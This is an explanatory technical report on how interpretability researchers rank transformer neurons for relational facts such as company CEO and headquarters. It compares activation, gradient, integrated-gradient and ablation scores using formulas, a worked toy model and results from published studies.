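# Locating relational knowledge in transformer neurons: how gradient, activation and ablation rankings compare

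## Relational facts and transformer neurons

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. After enough training, it completes "The CEO of NVIDIA is" correctly without a table of companies to consult. The information must be stored somewhere in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have spent years trying to find where, and much of their search has focused on single neurons, the network's smallest computing units.

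When a model names Jensen Huang as NVIDIA's chief executive, a neuron could matter to the answer because it is associated with NVIDIA, Huang, or chief executives in general. Researchers who want to know which usually start by ranking the model's neurons by how strongly each one fires, how sensitive the output is to it, or how much performance drops when they switch it off. These rankings often disagree. Some of the disagreement reflects how the models work, and some arises because people mean different things by "neuron" and "carries a relation".

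### Facts as triples

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (NVIDIA, company_ceo, Jensen Huang) in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms head, relation and tail for the same three parts, as in (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A template turns the triple into a prompt with the object missing. Liu and colleagues use "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" for company_ceo and "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of? Answer:" for company_hq. If the model supplies the object, it counts as knowing the fact.

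These two relations make a good test pair, since both take companies as subjects and ask for different things. Two companies and two relations give four prompts:

| | company_ceo | company_hq |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The CEO of NVIDIA is | The headquarters of NVIDIA are in the city of |
| Panasonic | The CEO of Panasonic is | The headquarters of Panasonic are in the city of |

A *relation neuron* for company_ceo would matter for every fact in the left column, whatever the company. The existence of such neurons is a hypothesis. A neuron specific to one subject would matter along one row. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports such neurons and calls them "entity cells". In the model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of them removed the model's recall of facts about the matching entity but left its recall of facts about other entities intact. A neuron might also matter in only a single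 cell of the table. Dai and colleagues use the term *knowledge neuron* for a neuron that their method ties to one particular fact.

Four prompts aren't enough to show that a neuron responds to the relation itself, though. A neuron that fires on the prompts in the left column may be responding to the word "CEO", in which case it would also fire on "The CEO resigned yesterday". Or it may be responding to the kind of answer the prompt calls for. Questions about a chief executive and about somebody's father both call for a person's name, and Liu and colleagues found that the neurons they identified for company_ceo overlapped with those for person_father. They also found overlap between company_ceo and company_hq, which share a kind of subject. When they ran the same search for concepts, some of the top neurons for "company" were also among those for company_ceo. Most neurons turned up in only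 one of the two searches, so the relation neurons and concept neurons are largely distinct. Still, to show that a neuron represents "CEO of", one has to rule out that it responds to companies in general or to any prompt where a person's name comes next.

### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, the smaller of the two models that Liu and colleagues studied), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. The running total is the *residual stream*, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write for layer i as

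r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. The model predicts "Jensen" at the position of "is", so anything it uses there about "CEO" or "NVIDIA" must have come through attention. Heads can therefore hold relational information too, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small set of heads carries a representation of the task to the position where recall happens.

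The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. An *MLP neuron* is one hidden unit of this block. In the simple form of the block, unit i computes

aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x),

and the block's output is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, apart from constant terms. Here x is the vector that enters the block, and kᵢ is the unit's input weight vector. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the direction of kᵢ. The function f is a simple nonlinear one, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result aᵢ is the *activation*, and it sets how much of the output weight vector vᵢ the unit adds to the residual stream.

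In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating the feed-forward layer as a memory, in which the vector kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, vᵢ is the value stored under that key, and aᵢ is the strength of the match. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 10 was labelled a "part of" relation. Its examples included "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" and a sentence placing *Toy Story* in a top ten.

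That looks a lot like a relation neuron, and it is one reason people search for relations in feed-forward blocks. Another is that these blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. However, the relation label is based only on the 25 strongest examples, which don't show how the neuron behaves on weaker ones or whether the model's answers depend on it.

Geva and colleagues also converted each value vᵢ into a ranking of the vocabulary. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed its key's best example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. The output therefore comes mostly from units acting in combination, which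 makes it hard to credit an answer to one neuron.

### What counts as a neuron

The two-vector picture fits BERT, the older model that Dai and colleagues studied. Most recent open models have a gated block instead, a design that Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. A gated unit has three weight vectors, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out as follows:

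g = w_gate · x

u = w_in · x

a = Swish(g) × u

The unit then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Swish(g) is g multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g, so it is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. In Llama, the three vectors belong to the gate, up and down projection matrices.

"The activation" could mean u, g or a, and the choice affects whether a unit appears to separate two relations. In an invented example, a unit has u = 3 on both the CEO prompt and the headquarters prompt, while g is 4 on the first and −4 on the second. Then a is about 11.8 on the CEO prompt and about −0.2 on the headquarters prompt. The unit separates the two relations sharply if we record g or a, but shows no difference if we record u.

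When g is large and u is negative, a is negative and the unit subtracts its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the unit's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a is therefore an arbitrary result of training, and a ranking by highest a will miss a unit that has the same effect through large negative values.

Liu and colleagues define a neuron as a column of any weight matrix in the block, so they count the outputs of all three projections. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 gate outputs, 11,008 up outputs and 4,096 down outputs, for a total of 835,584 neurons over 32 layers. Counting hidden units instead gives 352,256. The down outputs differ in kind from the gate and up outputs because each one is a coordinate of the block's output and mixes contributions from all 11,008 hidden units.

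In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with one matrix at a time, setting the 3,000 top-ranked outputs to zero. Zeroing gate outputs gave results that resembled those of their main experiment. Zeroing up outputs hardly reduced performance on most relations, and zeroing down outputs caused no consistent drop. Setting either g or u to zero has the same effect on a hidden unit, because a becomes zero and the unit contributes nothing. The difference between the gate and up results must therefore come from which units the two rankings put at the top.

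Results from a different task suggest that it is better to count hidden units than coordinates of the block's output. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about a hundredth as many components when they used hidden-unit activations instead of output coordinates. They hypothesize that single hidden units are natural places for training to store information because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the block's output.

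Other studies use "neuron" even more loosely. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use it to mean one of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation between layers, which is not part of a feed-forward block.

| Study | What it counts as a neuron | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | hidden unit | 65,536 in 16 layers |
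| Dai and colleagues | hidden unit | 36,864 in 12 layers |
| Liu and colleagues | each gate, up or down output | 835,584 in 32 layers |
| Antverg and Belinkov | coordinate of a word's representation | 768 per layer |

In this report, "MLP neuron" means one hidden unit unless otherwise noted. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token of the prompt. Dai and colleagues use the position of the missing word, while Liu and colleagues average over the prompt, so a neuron that activates strongly at "CEO" can get the same score as one that activates strongly at the final token.

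### What it means to carry a relation

Even when everyone agrees on the unit, the claim that a neuron "carries" company_ceo can mean three things. The relation may be *readable* from the neuron, so that an observer given only its activation could tell CEO prompts from headquarters prompts better than by guessing. The model may *use* the neuron, so that changing its activation changes the model's answers about chief executives. Or the neuron may have *learned* the relation, meaning that training on facts about chief executives altered its weights.

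A neuron can easily carry readable information that the model does not use. For example, it might fire on every CEO prompt while its output vector points in a direction that makes no difference to the answer. Antverg and Belinkov compared readable information with used information for grammatical attributes such as number, in a multilingual version of BERT. Two of their rankings came from probes, small classifiers that learn to predict the attribute from the representation. The third compared a coordinate's average value across the attribute's labels. They then altered the top-ranked coordinates inside the model and observed its predictions. The readable information and the information the model used only partly overlapped. The comparison of averages did not excel at supplying the probes with information, but the model used the coordinates it picked more than those picked by the probe-based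 rankings.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar requirement from philosophy, Harding's "use criterion", under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information in its activations to perform the task.

Activation scores measure how well a relation can be read from a neuron, by comparing the neuron's values on prompts of that relation with its values on prompts of other relations. Ablation scores measure how much the model uses the neuron, by replacing its activation with zero or another fixed value and recording how the answer changes. Gradient scores estimate use from how the output responds to small changes in the activation. An ablation or gradient score is evidence about a particular relation, such as *company_ceo*, only if the effect is specific to that relation. If removing a neuron ruins every answer, the model uses that neuron, but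 the result is not evidence that the neuron has a particular role in *company_ceo*.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives how one training step changes a simple feed-forward block. Let δ be the gradient of the training error with respect to the block's output, which is the direction of output change that would raise the error fastest. At a single token position, the gradient for a neuron's output vector vᵢ is aᵢδ, and the gradient for its input vector kᵢ is a multiple of the input x. With several tokens, these terms add up. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the step adds or subtracts copies of the current input in kᵢ and pushes vᵢ towards the token the model should have produced. Katz and colleagues call the first change the imprint and the second the shift.

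A training step on "The CEO of NVIDIA is Jensen Huang" changes the output vector of practically every active neuron, in proportion to its activation. The change alone is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes the relation. Its size also matters, as does whether the model later relies on it. The change is also not specific to the relation, because the input x at "is" already combines "CEO" with "NVIDIA", and the output vector shifts towards "Jensen". To isolate a change specific to company_ceo, an experimenter has to vary the companies and names and see which changes recur.

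Katz and colleagues take the gradient with respect to a neuron's *weights*, which gives the change that training would make. Gradient rankings instead take the derivative with respect to the neuron's *activation*, with the weights held fixed. A high gradient rank is evidence about how the trained model produces its answer, but it does not show which training examples shaped the neuron.

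## How the three scores are computed, and why they can disagree

To rank neurons for a relation such as company_ceo, researchers run a model on prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is" and score every neuron. An activation score uses only aᵢ, the activation of neuron i. Gradient and ablation scores also use y, a measure of how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Common choices for y are the answer's probability, its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) and the gap between its logit and that of a wrong answer.

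### The formulas

The simplest activation score is an average:

mean activation = average of aᵢ on the relation's prompts

A neuron that fires strongly on any text also gets a high average. Subtracting μᵢ, the neuron's average on prompts of other relations, removes this effect:

activation difference = mean activation − μᵢ

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to the neuron. If aᵢ rises by a tiny amount ε, y rises by about ε times the gradient:

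gradient = ∂y/∂aᵢ

This is an effect per unit of activation, so it ignores how active the neuron is. Multiplying by the activation takes that into account:

gradient times activation = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

The slope at a single point can mislead when the output curves. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*, which average the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values. They designed the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but the formula works for neurons too. With a baseline of zero, it is

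integrated gradients = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂y(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

where a is the list of all the neurons' activations. As α goes from 0 to 1, every neuron in the list grows from zero to its actual value at the same rate. In a deep network it is simplest to do this for one layer at a time, because changing one layer also changes the neurons above it. Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps from a baseline of zero.

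Ablation scores need no slope. Writing y(aᵢ ← c) for the output that the model recomputes with neuron i fixed at a constant c, the two most common versions are

zero ablation = y − y(aᵢ ← 0)

mean ablation = y − y(aᵢ ← μᵢ)

A positive score means that the neuron was helping the correct answer.

Gradient and ablation scores differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers have to average them, and the result depends on whether they keep the signs. A neuron that adds 1 to y for NVIDIA and subtracts 1 for Panasonic has an average effect of zero but an average absolute effect of 1. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) average the absolute values of their gradient estimates so that opposite effects do not cancel. Keeping the signs may be better in a search for relation neurons, because a signed average favours neurons that push y in the same direction for every company.

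### A model with five neurons

Suppose that a model has only five neurons, and that its output for the correct answer is

y = 2a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 3a₃ + min(1, a₄ + a₅)

The last term grows with a₄ + a₅ until it reaches 1, and then stays there. On every prompt of the relation, the activations are (1, 5, 0, 1, 1), so y = 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 3.5. On prompts of other relations, the average activations are (0.2, 5, 0, 0, 0).

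| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation difference | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, one neuron at a time | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons scaled together | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

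Neuron 2 has the highest activation, neuron 3 has the highest gradient, and neuron 1 ranks first under both kinds of ablation. Neurons 4 and 5 tie for first by activation difference. The rankings disagree because each score measures a different property of the neuron.

Neuron 2 has an activation of 5 for every relation, so it ranks first by activation but has an activation difference of zero. It adds 0.5 to this answer, and setting it to zero removes that contribution. Mean ablation has no effect because it replaces the neuron's activation with its mean on the other relations' prompts, which is also 5.

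Neuron 3 never fires on these prompts, but the output would rise steeply if it did, so its gradient is 3. Both ablation scores are zero because there is no activity to remove. A plain gradient ranking can fill up with neurons like this. They may be useful to someone who wants to steer the model by switching them on, but they do not contribute to the model's answer.

Neurons 4 and 5 fire only on this relation's prompts, and they are redundant because either one is enough to bring the last term to its maximum of 1. Silencing just one leaves the term at 1, so each gets an ablation score of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because the term is flat where a₄ + a₅ = 2. Silencing both lowers the output by 1, twice the drop from silencing neuron 2. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore gives the two most selective neurons in the model the same score as one that never fires. Ablation scores are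 even harder to interpret in real models, where later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

Ablating neurons in pairs could address this, but the 352,256 MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B form about 62 billion pairs. Kramár and colleagues tested an approach that needs less computation. They intervene on random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. If each neuron in the example has an even chance of being in the subset, silencing neuron 4 causes a drop of 1 when neuron 5 is also silent and no drop otherwise. Its average effect is 0.5, so this method would detect the pair. However, the estimate is noisy and depends on the size of the subsets.

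Gradient times activation agrees with zero ablation for all five neurons, but it can't replace ablation in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, yet setting x to zero lowers the output by 1. The last term of the five-neuron example becomes this function if a single neuron with activation 2 replaces neurons 4 and 5.

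### When integrated gradients and ablation are the same thing

The integral in the formula above scales all neurons together. If it instead scales one neuron from zero to its actual value and holds the other inputs to the computation fixed, the result is exactly the zero-ablation score.

Let f(t) be the model's output when neuron i has the value t. Then f(aᵢ) is the ordinary output y, and f(0) is the output after zero ablation. The single-neuron version of integrated gradients is

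aᵢ · ∫₀¹ f′(αaᵢ) dα

Substituting t = αaᵢ, so that dt = aᵢ dα, turns this into

∫ f′(t) dt from 0 to aᵢ = f(aᵢ) − f(0) = y − y(aᵢ ← 0)

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. It holds even if f has kinks, as ReLU networks do, provided f doesn't jump. If aᵢ is zero, both sides are zero.

A "gradient method" can therefore be equivalent to an ablation. Dai and colleagues define their score for BERT in this way, with one neuron moving from zero and the answer's probability as the output. Taken literally, their formula gives the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero, apart from the error of approximating the integral with 20 steps. However, their running time suggests that their program scaled many neurons together. Moving each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately through 20 steps on 9 prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations. They report an average of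 13.3 seconds for a fact with 9 prompts, which would require about half a million evaluations a second.

The identity fails for joint scaling because the slope for one neuron can depend on the values of the others. When neuron 4 moves alone, a₅ stays at 1, so the last term stays at its maximum of 1 and the slope is zero throughout. When all five neurons move together, the last term is min(1, 2α). Its slope with respect to a₄ is 1 until α reaches one half and zero afterwards, which averages to 0.5. The two versions agree whenever y is a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron, as it is for neurons 1, 2 and 3.

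Joint-scaling scores add up to the total change in the output, a useful property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. By the chain rule, the derivative of y(αa) with respect to α is the sum over all neurons of aᵢ · ∂y(αa)/∂aᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that y(a) − y(0) equals the sum of the scores. In the example, the scores add up to 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is the whole output. The zero-ablation scores add up to only 2.5, because no neuron's score includes the last term of y.

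Ablation makes the opposite mistake when an output depends on neurons acting together. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, another example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The output is 1, and setting either variable to zero reduces it to 0, so each variable gets an ablation score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it determines the minimum at every point of the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the variables could be switched on, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these divisions over another seems somewhat subjective. So even when the scores of relation neurons add up to the full output, they are only one of several ways to divide it among the neurons.

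### Attribution patching and its cost

Measuring each neuron's effect directly is slow. *Activation patching*, the general form of ablation, replaces a neuron's activation aᵢ in one run with a′ᵢ, its activation in a run on a different prompt. Every neuron needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. *Attribution patching* avoids this by assuming that the output changes along a straight line:

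y(aᵢ ← a′ᵢ) − y ≈ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂y/∂aᵢ

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the output. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives ∂y/∂aᵢ for all neurons. Setting a′ᵢ to zero turns the right-hand side into −aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ, so gradient times activation is a linear estimate of how much the output drops under zero ablation.

For one prompt in Llama-2-7B, the costs compare as follows.

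| Score for every neuron | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Activation | 1 forward |
| Gradient, or gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching from a second prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Zero or mean ablation | 352,256 forward, plus 1 for comparison |
| Single-neuron integrated gradients, 20 steps | 7,045,120 forward and backward |

At an assumed 100 forward passes a second, zero ablation would take about an hour for one prompt and four days for a hundred. These figures also assume that each ablation silences a neuron at every token position at once. Treating positions separately multiplies the time by the number of tokens in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, counting each neuron once per token position.

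The accuracy of the straight-line estimate depends on how much the output curves. For a single neuron, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into ½δ² times the second derivative of the output, where δ is the change in activation, and a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ. They found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network and hardly any from the neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

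Measuring the neuron after its nonlinear function helps, and most rankings do this. Zhang and Wang report that adding the second-order term reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons measured before the function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons measured after it. They attribute the small gain to an almost linear response, which would leave little curvature to correct.

Their results on factual prompts are harder to interpret. For the five most important components, attribution patching had errors of 42 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects, compared with 15 to 22 per cent on a task about choosing the right name in a sentence. Integrated gradients, applied to each component along its own path, still had errors of 32 to 64 per cent on the factual task in the three models where the comparison was feasible. By the identity above, that method should approach the exact effect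 as the number of steps increases. Ten steps may be too few, but an error this large suggests that something besides curvature is involved, so the factual results are weak evidence against straight-line estimates themselves.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components in a small model. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the measured effects. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better overall than the slower method tested. A score can therefore estimate effect sizes poorly and still rank most of the important components near the top.

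Components that an estimate misses are a bigger problem for a search. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes. One is saturation, where the gradient is zero because the function is flat at the current value, as in the example of f(x). They found this mainly in attention. The other is cancellation, where a neuron raises the answer's score directly but lowers it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the straight-line estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the neuron falls far down the list. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, some neurons with large true effects had low estimated ranks. Recomputing the gradients with one layer blocked at a time brought the worst of these cases much closer to their true ranks.

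The choice of y can also make a gradient score uninformative. If y is a probability p, its slope with respect to the answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so every neuron's gradient is small when the model is confident in the answer. Syed and colleagues point out that every gradient is exactly zero when y measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, because that distance is at its minimum in the unmodified model. Ablation scores avoid this problem because they measure the effect of an actual change to the model.

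The usual compromise is to rank neurons by gradient and then check the top of the list by intervention. This catches neurons that the gradient overestimated, but misses those it underestimated so much that they never made the list. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses some of the exact measurements on a sample of neurons spread over the whole range of estimates. On a single prompt, many neurons' errors have the same sign, so the method uses the median error in the sample to correct the estimates for unmeasured neurons. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. However, adding the same constant to every unmeasured estimate does little to improve their order, so a smaller error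 doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking.

Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the original and replacement values. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that this gave the closer estimate at most of the places it tested inside the network. Those tests swapped a model's whole internal state at a position, so they don't establish how well the midpoint works for single neurons.

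### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but if the activation is normally around 5, later layers may never have received a zero from that neuron in training, and the damage may come from the unusual value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) distinguishes *deletion*, the loss of the information that the component carried, from *spoofing*, the harm from false or inconsistent information in the replacement.

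Mean ablation keeps the neuron at a typical level, which reduces spoofing. Resampling instead inserts the neuron's activation from a randomly chosen prompt, so every inserted value is realistic. Suppose neuron 1 in the example has an activation of 1 on a fifth of the other relations' prompts and 0 on the rest. Resampling then lowers the output by 2 four times out of five and otherwise leaves it unchanged, for an average drop of 1.6, the same as mean ablation. The two methods agree on average whenever the output depends linearly on the neuron, and can differ otherwise.

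Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* fixes a component at the constant c that minimizes g(c), the average difference between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the component fixed at c. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of values of g, which cannot be lower than the minimum. There is no formula for the best c, so finding it takes extra training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

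Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, using prompts that require the model to choose the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. They attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information.

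They also compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a nearly identical prompt with different names. The rank correlations were 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Zero ablation therefore changes the order of components as well as the size of their scores. The components were whole heads and blocks, though, and ablating a single neuron makes a much smaller change.

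Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a much smaller gap between zero ablation and mean ablation. They ablated randomly chosen coordinates inside attention heads, half of the total at a time, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. They also added peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value.

| Replacement for half the attention neurons | OPT 1.3B, per cent correct | Mistral 7B, per cent correct |
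|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Resampled from random or generated text | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 |

The order varied, and in RoBERTa, with 90 per cent of the neurons silenced, zero ablation preserved more accuracy than peak ablation. Pochinkov and colleagues note that most attention neurons have roughly symmetric distributions around zero, which explains why zero and mean ablation gave similar results. They left out MLP neurons because the activation function makes their distributions lopsided, so the choice between zero and the mean may matter more when a relation study ablates those neurons. Resampling may have done so badly in their tests because they drew on random characters, random tokens and generated text, while Li and Janson drew on other prompts of the same task.

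For relation neurons, the prompts used to compute the replacement value matter as much as the method. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on every prompt of the relation. If the experimenter takes the mean over those prompts alone, mean ablation replaces 1 with 1 and the score is zero. Optimal ablation also gives zero, because the least harmful constant on those prompts is 1. A perfect relation neuron, one that fires equally for every company, would therefore score zero under either method. The replacement value has to come from prompts of other relations, as the values of μᵢ in the example do.

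In their activation patching example, Kramár and colleagues replaced activations on a prompt about Barcelona with those from a prompt about Beijing. Both prompts ask for a city's country, so a neuron that represents only "country of" would have the same activation on both, and the patch would leave it unchanged. This comparison finds neurons that distinguish Barcelona from Beijing. Finding neurons for the relation requires a second prompt that keeps the city and asks about something else.

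### Measuring agreement between rankings

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-ranked neurons in one list that are also among the k highest in the other. If the lists were unrelated, each neuron in one top k would have a k/N chance of being in the other, where N is the total number of neurons, so the expected number in common would be k²/N and the expected overlap k/N.

*Spearman correlation* uses the complete lists. It replaces each score with its rank, gives tied neurons the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the five-neuron model, with k = 2, the overlap expected by chance is 4/5 = 0.8 neurons, or 40 per cent.

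| Pair of rankings | Neurons shared in the top 2 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation and zero ablation | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gradient and zero ablation | 1 | 0.34 |
| Activation difference and zero ablation | 0 | −0.35 |
| Activation difference and gradient | 0 | −0.81 |

The correlation in the last row is strongly negative because the redundant neurons have the highest activation differences and the lowest gradients, while the silent neuron 3 has the reverse. Plain activation has no clear top two because neurons 1, 4 and 5 tie for second place. Its Spearman correlation is 0.50 with zero ablation and −0.46 with the gradient. So "activation" and "gradient" rankings can agree or disagree with ablation depending on which version of each the researcher picked.

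In a real model, the two measures can give different impressions. Most neurons have almost no effect on a given answer, and their order is nearly random, but each counts as much in a Spearman correlation as the neurons at the top. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with measured effects using Kendall's τ, a similar statistic based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Across their models and tasks, τ ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Yet on the name-choosing task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important attention heads. Neither τ nor the overlap count shows that the missing head ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by the estimate.

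The overlap between two lists of neurons should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on the layers the neurons come from. Two lists of 3,000 neurons drawn at random from all 352,256 hidden units of Llama-2-7B would share about 26. If both methods select neurons only from the same layer, for reasons unrelated to the relation, the lists are drawn from just 11,008 units and would share about 818 by chance. An overlap of 500 is therefore far above the first chance level but below the second. If the comparison ignores layers, a shared preference for certain depths can look like agreement about particular neurons.

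## Gradients: knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues ranked BERT's neurons by integrated gradients and by activation, then switched off the top neurons from each ranking to see which set mattered more for recalling a fact. They posted the paper in 2021 and published it at a conference in 2022. Much of the later work on factual neurons builds on it or disputes it.

### How the method finds a fact's neurons

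BERT learns to fill in blanks, so the prompts are cloze sentences, which have a gap where the answer belongs, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They come from ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written templates for each relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four templates, Dai and colleagues had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

For each prompt, the method computes every neuron's integrated-gradients score and keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these may respond to grammar or to particular words, so the method then keeps only the neurons selected for more than 70 per cent of the prompts that paraphrase the same fact. Dai and colleagues adjust this percentage in steps of 5 points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

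The method found 4.13 neurons per fact, but that number results largely from the last step, so it isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons to store a fact.

The paraphrase filter also doesn't isolate neurons for the relation, because all the paraphrases of a fact have the same subject, relation and answer. A neuron that responds to "Ireland", or one that makes "Dublin" more likely in any context, can pass the filter as easily as a neuron for "capital of". Distinguishing these neurons requires comparing different facts.

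### One neuron or a whole layer

The equations in Dai and colleagues' paper change one neuron at a time, which is equivalent to zero ablation. The short running time suggests that the program scaled many neurons together, though the paper doesn't describe this. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes a related method, Neuron Integrated Gradients, in which all the activations in a layer change together as the network's input moves from a baseline to its actual value. This method takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients.

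The difference affects how much the main test can show, because the test sets the selected neurons to zero. If the scores came from moving one neuron at a time, the method had already picked the neurons that did the most damage when removed individually, so the test mostly confirms that removing several together also does damage. The test is a more independent check if the scores came from scaling a whole layer. In both cases the activation ranking is at a disadvantage, because it uses no information about the output.

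### Gradient against activation

The baseline scores each neuron by its raw activation, without subtracting the neuron's average on other prompts. It then applies the same threshold and paraphrase filter, tuned to give the same range of two to five neurons.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
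| Neurons in common, two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
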